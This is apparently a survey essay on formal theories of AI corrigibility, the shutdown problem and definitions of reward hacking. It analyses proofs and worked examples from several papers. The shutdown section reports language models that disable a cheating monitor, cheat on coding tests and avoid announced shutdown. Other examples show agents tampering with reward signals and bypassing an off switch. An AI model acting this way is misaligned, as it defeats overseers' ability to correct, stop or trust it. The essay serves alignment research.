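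But a weighted sum of five scores is still a single number. Over several rounds, Nayebi's agent maximizes the discounted sum of these numbers, so it is itself a scalar reward maximizer. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but a lexicographic agent would consult the second objective only to break ties on the first. With a weighted sum, enough small gains over many rounds can outweigh a large loss now. Making the scores depend on the agent's history and beliefs doesn't exempt it from the no-go theorem either, because Nayebi extends the theorem to history-dependent environments.

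The agent escapes the no-go theorem because the multi-round theorem leaves out tampering. Its proof assumes that no round's reward can exceed the sum of the weights, which is 20 in the example, and tampering could break this limit. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.02 and tampering gives the robot the worst possible score, −20, in that round and *r* in every later round. Behaving well forever is worth at most 12/0.98, or about 12.2. Tampering is worth −20 + *r*/49, which is more if *r* exceeds 1,580. The no-go theorem sets no upper limit on *r*, so the robot with five objectives would tamper too.

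Even a truly lexicographic robot would tamper if it could overwrite the signal for its first objective, so designers need some other protection. Nayebi suggests hard-wiring the objectives. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that would also have no reason to tamper, because it judges imagined futures by its current reward function.

The multi-round theorem also requires a very short-sighted agent. Breaking a rule now might increase later rewards, so the proof requires each safety margin to exceed the largest possible change in all later rewards. That change is 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest reward possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. The margin for side effects is smaller than their weight, and *M* is more than four times that weight because it includes the weight itself and three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so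 γ must be below 1/9. All future rounds together then count for less than an eighth as much as the present one.

Nayebi gives an upper limit of 1/3 for γ, but the argument raises the weight on side effects without raising the three weights that must stay above it. Nayebi suggests capping rewards when γ is larger. A cap that applies in every round also shrinks the safety margins, and no margin can be large enough once γ reaches 1/2.

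A small γ also weakens the guarantee for agents that learn their objectives imperfectly. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds is about 1.1 billion times the error measured relative to the safety margins. The single-round theorem is sound and useful, but it doesn't support the claim that separate objectives overcome a limit on scalar rewards.

### Rewriting a goal so that refusal gains nothing

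Hudson keeps the original goal and changes how the agent pursues it. The agent first gets the option of refusing any update to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing requests. The new reward for an action is a forecast of how well the original goal would be met if the agent took that action and refused all updates. The agent gets this reward even if it accepts updates, plus a small bonus for accepting.

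Suppose a robot is crossing a room to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With a bonus of 0.1, the values might be:

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Block requests first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, then accept | 9 | 9.1 |
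| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if anyone asks. Hudson proves that this approach works for any goal that doesn't directly value the agent's having a particular goal. It doesn't reduce performance before the first request, as long as the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its hidden goal. No other corrigible goal does better by the standards of the original goal.

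The new agent has a discount factor of 0, so it maximizes only its immediate reward. It still plans ahead because that reward is a forecast of long-run value. Hudson also proves that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid being interrupted partway through one, its reward can depend only on its situation and its choice, not on what happens next.

Nayebi's no-go theorem doesn't rule out Hudson's agent, which maximizes a scalar reward, because the theorem assumes a discount factor above 0 and Hudson's agent has a discount factor of 0. Hudson's agent also receives its reward before its action takes effect, so later tampering can't change it, and the forecast must judge the future by the original reward function. Nayebi's multi-round theorem requires an agent that is almost as short-sighted. Although the two proposals look like opposites, both keep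 the agent from giving up obedience now for reward later.

Hudson's agent violates Thornley's condition that an agent not care whether it has manipulated the button, because its reward depends directly on what it chooses. Thornley's worry about training such preferences therefore applies if developers have to teach the agent this reward. Hudson answers that the reward discourages any way of preventing updates that requires the agent to give something up, so nobody has to list the methods. It doesn't discourage methods that require no sacrifice, so, like Thornley's proposal, it relies on resistance requiring the agent to give something up.

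Corrigible successors are harder. Hudson's extension penalizes actions that create incorrigible agents, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions those are.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73.4% of the time. When a prompt told them to pursue the rewritten goal, that rate fell to 1.0%. They still cheated 92.2% of the time, and the monitor caught almost every case. Hudson hasn't yet trained language models on the rewritten goal, so these results show only how they respond to a prompt.

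### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the 2024 essay series *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* that corrigibility should be an agent's only ultimate goal. Such an agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to preserve its overseers' ability to correct it. For example, it would clean a room because they asked it to, not because it valued clean rooms.

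Harms argues that any second goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction whenever that goal conflicts with corrigibility. An agent that wants only to be corrigible, but has learned the idea slightly wrong, would help people find and fix the mistake. Harms would therefore object to Thornley's and Hudson's proposals, which let agents keep almost any goal. Since he thinks obedience, honesty and caution all follow from one simple idea, he would also object to Nayebi's list.

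Harms doubts that he can express this idea as a formula. He offers one based on how far people's values shape what happens, but he calls it "faux" corrigibility. His caution is reasonable, since a formula that leaves something out could become a proxy that the agent exploits. But without a formula, nobody can prove that an agent is corrigible in Harms's sense, or that a nearly corrigible agent would improve. His claim that a single goal is safer is plausible, but it has much less formal support than the other proposals.

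### What the human doesn't know

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has written code to delete files from its owner's computer. The owner knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties get the same payoff from running the code:

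| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the owner can't tell which kind of code it has written. The average payoff from approving is −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the owner refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, for an expected payoff of (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, the assistant bypasses its off switch when the code is legacy, even though the owner is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

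Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often in optimal play. In this example, if the owner doesn't know the version either, the best possible payoff is 0.5, which the two get if the assistant always asks and the owner always says yes. Once the owner learns the version, asking every time is no longer optimal, although better information never lowers the best achievable payoff.

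They also identify when the original result still holds. The assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing useful to what the human already knows, or if it can tell the human everything it has seen. In the example, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", is enough to raise the payoff of always asking to 2.

Nayebi's agent would wait in this game whatever anyone knew, because waiting is its top priority. If it couldn't send messages, always waiting would lower the payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi regards this consistency as an advantage, which it is if the designers got the payoffs wrong, but it loses value if they got them right. Nayebi's version of the game does allow truthful messages, which remove the conflict in this example.

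### When several agents can act

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, keep a well-informed human and add more agents. They first work out when a single agent defers to a human who makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a number β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent then defers exactly when

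|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the agent defers if the expected value of acting is between −2 and 2. If β rises to 2, the range shrinks to between −1 and 1. A confident agent with an unreliable overseer decides for itself instead of deferring.

Their main example has two rival nations, each with an AI system that has detected a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for approval or switch off. The first system's payoffs are below, and the second's mirror them:

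| First system | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting is best, so each system is corrigible on its own. If the other acts, acting is best. Both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither system gains by changing its choice alone. If each system expects the other either to act or to wait, it will act only if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to act.

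Agrawal and colleagues conclude that corrigibility is not compositional, meaning that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. Their definition is strict because it requires every agent to prefer waiting in every equilibrium. In this example, both systems prefer the equilibrium where they wait, so good communication between the nations might be enough to reach it. The example also depends on rivalry, whereas all agents in their general model share the same payoffs. In that model, waiting is never worse for either agent if the human is perfectly rational and nobody is uncertain. Even with these limits, the result shows that proving each system safe alone doesn't guarantee that they are safe together.

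### Before and after someone asks

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the danger is narrower than most of these theories assume. His version of the problem concerns only situations where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In those situations the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently. An agent that ignores a shutdown notice to finish mathematics problems fails Thornley's standard but not Thorstad's.

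Thorstad also distinguishes unconditional preferences from conditional ones. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request can change those preferences, both because it is evidence of danger and because it gives an agent that respects people's wishes a reason to comply.

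For example, suppose a robot values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. After receiving an urgent request, it concludes that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the robot shuts down.

Thorstad cites tests in which three older models avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. None of these tests involved an agent that stood to gain much by avoiding shutdown.

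Thornley's paper contains material for a reply. He wants a safeguard that works even if developers fail to give the agent good goals, and an agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to treat human alarm as bad news. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent may still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that anyone who assumes it wouldn't should defend that assumption. He is right that the theorem doesn't show the agent would be so indifferent. But designers who want a safeguard against badly flawed goals can't assume that the agent will care enough to heed the warning.

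Thorstad also complains that safety designs can make agents worse at their work. A team including Thornley trained agents to choose at random between games of different lengths. Suppose such an agent can collect 1 coin in a two-step game, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect 2. Choosing between the two with equal odds earns an average of 1.5 coins, while always extending the game earns 2. If the longer game offered 101 coins, the averages would be 51 and 101, and the loss grows without limit as that reward increases.

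As Thorstad notes, the team acknowledges that its measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. A defender can add that agents outside the laboratory rarely choose exactly how long they will run. When every length remains possible, Thornley's agent doesn't choose at random, and it can still make long-term investments. But it won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely, so some of the loss remains. Hudson's proposal answers the general complaint better, because its theorem guarantees no loss before the first request.

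### Which theories conflict

The theories make different assumptions about the agent, the people overseeing it and what each of them knows:

| Theory | Agent's preferences | Human rationality | Information | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley | Complete in the second and third theorems, incomplete in the proposal | No assumption | Agent has its own beliefs about a press | One |
| Nayebi | Weighted sum of five objectives | Needed only for benefit, not for deference | Human and agent each see part | One, plus any it creates |
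| Hudson | Almost any goal, rewritten to be short-sighted | No assumption | Agent knows its own goal and forecasts accurately | One, plus any it creates in an extension |
| Harms | Corrigibility only | People make mistakes | Not specified | One |
| Garber and colleagues | Same payoff as the human | Perfect | Human and agent each see part | One |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Expected utility, with shared payoffs in the general model | Imperfect | Human knows the true payoffs, agents don't | Two or more |
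| Thorstad | Some concern for people | Requests are credible warnings | Agent learns from a request | One |

Some of these differences are disagreements, while others only reflect different questions:

| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley and Thorstad | Conflict | Can designers assume that the agent cares about people's requests? |
| Thornley and Hudson | Conflict | Can designers rely on an agent's preferences about its own actions? |
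| Nayebi and Garber and colleagues | Conflict | Should an agent wait when waiting lowers the human's payoff? |
| Harms and Nayebi | Conflict | Is corrigibility one goal or several? |
| Harms and Hudson | Conflict | Can a corrigible agent safely keep another goal? |
| Nayebi and Hudson | Different questions | The no-go theorem covers agents that value future rewards, and Hudson's agent doesn't |
| Garber and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues | Different questions | One theory adds private information, the other adds agents |

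More theorems won't settle most of the conflicts in the table. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what training is likely to produce, which is partly an empirical question. Nayebi disagrees with Garber's group about how far designers should trust the payoffs they wrote down.

### Applying the six tests

"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (Garber et al.) passes the three tests for a generalization. It recovers the original game's result that a robot can always defer to a rational human who knows at least as much as it does. It extends to cases where the robot has private information, which the original game can't express. It also corrects the original game by exposing its assumption that the human knows everything relevant.

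The theory of several agents also generalizes the original game, since it reduces to that game with an error-prone human when all the agents but one are switched off. Neither extension contains the other, because the human in Agrawal's model sees the true payoffs and Garber's model has only one robot. A theory of several agents with private information would have to combine the two.

Thornley's theorems broadly reproduce the earlier finding that expected utility maximizers often have a motive to manipulate the shutdown button, and they extend it to agents that no utility function can describe. They also pass the exclusion test. An agent that met all the conditions of the first theorem, preferred to keep running and still left the button alone would refute that theorem.

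The proposed remedies don't generalize one another. Hudson's theorem doesn't imply Thornley's result about incomplete preferences, and neither implies Nayebi's theorem about waiting. Hudson's theorem passes the exclusion test because it rules out any corrigible goal that serves the original goal better. Harms's theory fails the test for now because it has no agreed formula, so people can always dispute whether a misbehaving agent was corrigible in his sense.

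There is more evidence of researchers using this work than there was for the causal model alone. Nayebi adapts the game from Garber's group and uses Carey and Everitt's theorem in a proof, and Thornley's proposal has led to training experiments. These researchers build on one another's models, but they haven't agreed on what preferences a corrigible agent should have.

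## Rival definitions of reward hacking

Theories of reward hacking all concern an agent that scores well on a proxy reward but does worse by the true reward. They differ on what the agent does worse than. Researchers have built separate definitions that compare it with some other policy, with itself earlier in training, with the system it replaced, and with the best policy available.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

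The older and looser idea behind these definitions is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen:

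- Regressional: picking the options with the highest scores also selects for errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over an ordinary range, and optimization leaves that range. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for.
- Causal: acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. Longer answers may be better on average because well-informed writers have more to say, but paying for length produces longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.
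- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the proxy. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

One failure can have several of these causes. An adversary, for instance, can cause a failure through any of the other three. Authors also define the categories differently. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal only if someone intervenes in the system, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the causal variant as a generalization of the regressional one. The overlap and disagreement do little harm in a checklist, but anyone who wants to prove something about Goodhart's law has to choose a narrower definition first.

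The regressional variant doesn't have to make outcomes worse. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and measurement error, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. An option that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. High scores overstate quality on average, but selecting for higher scores still raises expected quality.

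Whether this continues at the extremes depends on how often huge errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that errors with a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, can make further optimization useless or harmful. Their analysis assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If goal and error follow bell curves with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and *a* is larger than *b*, the expected goal among options that score above a high threshold *m* is about

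*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, this is 0.8*m* when *c* is 0 and about 0.71*m* when *c* is 1. Setting *c* to 0 gives back the independent case, so this part of the work is a true generalization. Majka and El-Mhamdi's claim that they also subsume the earlier finding about heavy tails is less convincing. In their example, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and no choice of parameters makes the error and the goal independent. A thinner tail also does more damage in their example, which is the reverse of what happens under independence.

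### Two rewards that disagree about a pair of policies

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, so a pair tied under either reward doesn't count.

Their first theorem, that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable when all randomized policies are available, also holds for many smaller sets of policies. The smaller set only has to contain an "open" set, which roughly means that it includes some policy along with every policy reached by slightly changing that policy's action probabilities. Designers therefore can't avoid hackability by considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both of those sets contain open sets.

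The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree about which policy is best and which is worst, but disagree about a third. Under the proxy, the third policy is worth as much as a 40% chance of following the best policy and otherwise following the worst. Under the true reward, it is worth as much as a 60% chance. Tossing a fair coin between the best and worst policies then beats the third policy under the proxy but loses to it under the true reward. Avoiding such reversals requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical. For agents that can't remember a coin toss, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.

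The second theorem concerns finite sets of policies, where a useful safe proxy always exists. To find one, gradually change the true reward towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies. Before any pair reverses, it has to tie, and the reward at the first tie is unhackable. (The statement needs one more condition, supplied by *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a line.)

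A safe proxy can still be fragile. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to a robot's owner, and the proxy gives 1 point per room. If the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, a set of rooms that scores higher is never worth less. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning only the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 points to 1) and is worth less (2.5 to 3).

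Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no robot would discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) connects the definition to the training of models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. The proxy is the share of answers that the checker accepts, and the true reward is the share that are correct. In the paper's model of training, hacking in Skalse's sense occurs exactly when correctness falls at any point, even if it later recovers. Suppose that at first 50% of answers are correct and accepted, while 10% are wrong but accepted, and that these figures later rise to 60% and 30%. Wrong answers have grown from a sixth to a third of those accepted,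 but no hacking has occurred, because more answers are correct than before. If the figures then move to 55% and 40%, hacking has occurred, because fewer answers are correct.

### Past the peak

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) compare a policy with earlier stages of its training. They look for the typical Goodhart curve, in which the true reward rises with the proxy and then drops.

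Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the robot has three hours, and an hour in the attic is worth 1 to the owner and an hour in the kitchen 2. The proxy has these values the wrong way round. The robot starts out idle and improves its proxy score by the steepest route, adding two hours of attic for every hour of kitchen. At two hours and one hour its time runs out. It can now raise its score only by swapping kitchen time for attic time, and it ends up spending all three hours in the attic:

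| | Attic hours | Kitchen hours | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| End | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The same thing happens in any finite MDP. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward points in some direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, both increase until training hits a face. Training then continues along the face, which can lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the rewards makes this less likely.

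The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 trials with small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards. The drop is therefore common enough to occur without a special construction, but it is not universal. The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for real systems, because their designers don't choose rewards at random.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that a stopping rule prevents the drop if designers know an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is about 37° and the threshold is 1.34. The robot gains 2.24 per unit while filling its three hours and 0.71 while swapping kitchen for attic, so the rule stops training at the peak. In the trials, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the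 environment. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy might fall.

### Worse than the starting point

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

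In one of the paper's examples, a few automated cars help regulate traffic in a simulation. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the people waiting on the ramps never get to work.

This definition leads to a guarantee. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, let *r* be the correlation, and let χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measure how far a policy's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Then

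true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence from the base policy of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25 and the policy may be worse than the base. Developers can therefore avoid hacking by penalizing divergence from the base policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy had a true score of about −72,600. Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000, while training with the best version of the penalty raised it to −47,600. The paper proves only that the true reward can't fall below the base policy's while the bound is at or above zero, not that it will increase.

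### Four verdicts on three policies

Suppose an agent can follow policy *a*, *b* or *c*:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Skalse and colleagues would call these rewards hackable, because the proxy ranks *b* above *c* and the true reward ranks *c* above *b*. *Correlated Proxies* would not if *a* is the base policy and the proxy meets the correlation condition, because *b*, the optimal policy under the proxy, has a true reward of 2 and *a* has only 1. Under Karwowski and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the path training takes. Training that goes from *a* through *c* to *b* loses half of the possible range of true reward in the last step, while training that jumps straight from *a* to *b* loses none. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill,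 2025) calls a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy falls short of the true optimum, as *b* does.

The classification under *Correlated Proxies* changes if *c* is the base policy, because optimizing the proxy then lowers the true reward from 3 to 2. The rewards are the same, so hackability under this definition depends partly on which policy the developers started with.

The definitions are more closely related than this suggests. If optimizing a proxy leads from the base policy to one with a higher proxy score but lower true reward, those two policies are a reversed pair. Apart from ties, then, every proxy that is hackable by the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is also hackable by Skalse's. The same is true of any proxy whose optimization makes true reward peak and then drop. The converse fails, even outside cases like the one above. For example, a reward for the exact opposite of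 what people want is hackable by Skalse's definition, but *Correlated Proxies* doesn't count it as a proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* overlooks the theorem about finite sets when it calls the older definition too restrictive, but the criticism is fair for modern training, in which models adjust their probabilities continuously.

Each definition suits a different decision. Skalse's is for someone who needs a guarantee without knowing how training will go, and Karwowski's is for someone deciding when to stop training. The base-policy definition helps a developer decide whether to deploy a new policy or keep the old one. The definition based on shortfall from the optimum helps a developer decide whether to repair the reward.

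Experimenters often use the term in yet another way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) lists exploits and counts an agent as having hacked if it triggers any of them during a series of games. Hacks defined this way are easy to count, but the definition doesn't compare two rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool use on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Such rates measure how often a model takes certain shortcuts, and no theorem about reversed pairs predicts them.

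### Neglecting what nobody measures

Several frameworks published in 2026 try to explain reward hacking in general. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* qualities of its work, of which evaluators measure only *K*. More effort improves a quality, with diminishing returns. If people give quality *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ and the evaluation rewards it with a weight of *r*ᵢ, the agent behaves as though its weight were

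- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if evaluators measure it
- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if they don't

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent rather than the true goal.

Suppose people give correctness and readability a weight of 1 each in a coding agent's work, but evaluators reward only correctness, with a weight of 3. With λ = 0.5, the agent averages the two sets of weights, which gives 2 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. If each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, an agent with 17 units of effort spends 16 on correctness and 1 on readability. The total value to people is 4 + 1 = 5, while an even split would give 5.83, so they lose 14%. Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind always occurs under their axioms, and that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than is ideal.

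The conclusion that reward hacking is inevitable depends on comparing the agent with the ideal. If the previous system achieved a total of 4, the new agent is an improvement and would not count as a reward hacker under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents that use many tools. If every pair of tools creates a new quality to check, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that uses five measures per tool covers at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends towards zero as the number of tools grows, unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of that number.

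The paper then claims that hacking gets worse without bound, but this doesn't follow. With the weights from the coding example, if evaluators measure one quality out of 10, that quality gets 64% of the effort and people lose 18% of the ideal total. If evaluators measure one out of 100, it gets 14% of the effort and the loss falls to 4%. The proof assumes that distortion grows with the unmeasured share and cites the first proposition for this, but that proposition shows only that distortion exists.

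One of their practical predictions also fails as stated. They define a quality's "distortion index" as the agent's weight for it divided by its true weight, and say that a measured quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort if all qualities respond to effort in the same way. Suppose three equally important qualities have indices of 10, 1.1 and 0.5, again with square-root returns. The quality with an index of 1.1 gets about 1% of the effort instead of a third, because its share depends on how its index compares with the others.

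Wang and Huang label two further claims as conjectures. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work that is harder to check. There may then be a range in which a more capable agent serves people less well. They also assert, without proof, that better evaluation and better-internalized goals reinforce each other.

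The main theorem has a precedent in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a worker who is paid for easily measured tasks will neglect the others, and Wang and Huang describe their result as a specific instance of this. In the 1991 theory, the employer also chooses how strongly to reward each task. Strong incentives produce more effort and more distortion, so a fixed wage is sometimes best. Wang and Huang's model leaves out this trade-off, because the agent always spends its whole budget. Cutting the reward for correctness from 3 to 1 reduces the loss from 14% to 5%, and cutting it almost to zero would remove nearly all of it, so designers in this model have no reason to reward anything. The paper adds that AI developers can often calculate what a reward model responds to, which an employer can't do with a human supervisor.

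A closer precedent in alignment is Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), it formalizes the idea that leaving some preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when resources are limited. Skalse and colleagues add that the true reward can become arbitrarily low in that model, but only under certain assumptions about costs and benefits. In Wang and Huang's model, by contrast, neglect can't push any quality below zero.

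### How much a safe reward would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

They define catastrophe with two baselines. The first is the best policy that uses no information about the world or about people's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward and may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. The first baseline resembles the base policy in *Correlated Proxies*, except that a base policy usually has some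 skill.

Let *V* be the threshold, *q* a number slightly above the average result of maximizing an arbitrary reward, and *p* the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. To stay above the threshold, a proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

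The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible and has to supply alternatives. With *V* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is small compared with modern training data. The paper's own illustration gives millions or billions of terabytes because it assumes that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes.

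The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't have this independence. A second theorem requires independence only between groups of outcomes, where all the outcomes in a group have the same value, and *p* becomes the probability of reaching a group. The paper argues informally that this changes little, using the extreme case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running" is much easier to reach than any exact sequence of events, and if *p* is one half, the bound is under 5 bits. The claim that real objectives tend towards catastrophe therefore depends on an assumption about how finely human values divide possible futures.

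A third theorem is more encouraging. However little information a proxy can contain, some proxy, optimized to some limited degree, does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that such policies sometimes differ in value. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the degree of optimization. Marklund and colleagues suggest penalizing departures from a base policy as one practical way to limit optimization, and *Correlated Proxies* gives a bound for that case.

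### Compression and faulty evaluators

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a "proxy compression hypothesis". People care about many features of an answer, but an evaluator compresses them into one score, so good and bad answers can score the same. Optimization then pushes models towards bad answers that score well, and models and evaluators adapt to each other in ways that preserve the evaluators' blind spots. The survey uses the hypothesis to sort hacks into four levels, from padding an answer to tampering with the tests. It states the hypothesis in symbols but doesn't prove it.

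Part of it follows from Skalse's first theorem. Suppose a correct answer with sound reasoning is worth 2, a correct answer with invented reasoning is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a checker gives any correct answer a score of 1. The checker ties the two kinds of correct answer but never scores a worse outcome above a better one. But a model that answers correctly with sound reasoning 60% of the time and otherwise gives no answer is worth 1.2 and scores 0.6, while one that always answers correctly with invented reasoning is worth 1 and scores 1. Once policies can mix outcomes, losing a distinction between outcomes reverses the ranking of some policies. The claims about stronger optimization and mutual adaptation are empirical, and the theorem doesn't address them.

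Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, attributes reward hacking to weaknesses in the evaluator. An agent that runs an experiment many times and reports the best run exploits the evaluator's poor control of variance, and an agent that gains access to the hidden tests exploits the evaluator's lack of integrity. This definition is useful because each exploit shows what to repair. The paper provides a way to describe systems but proves no theorems.

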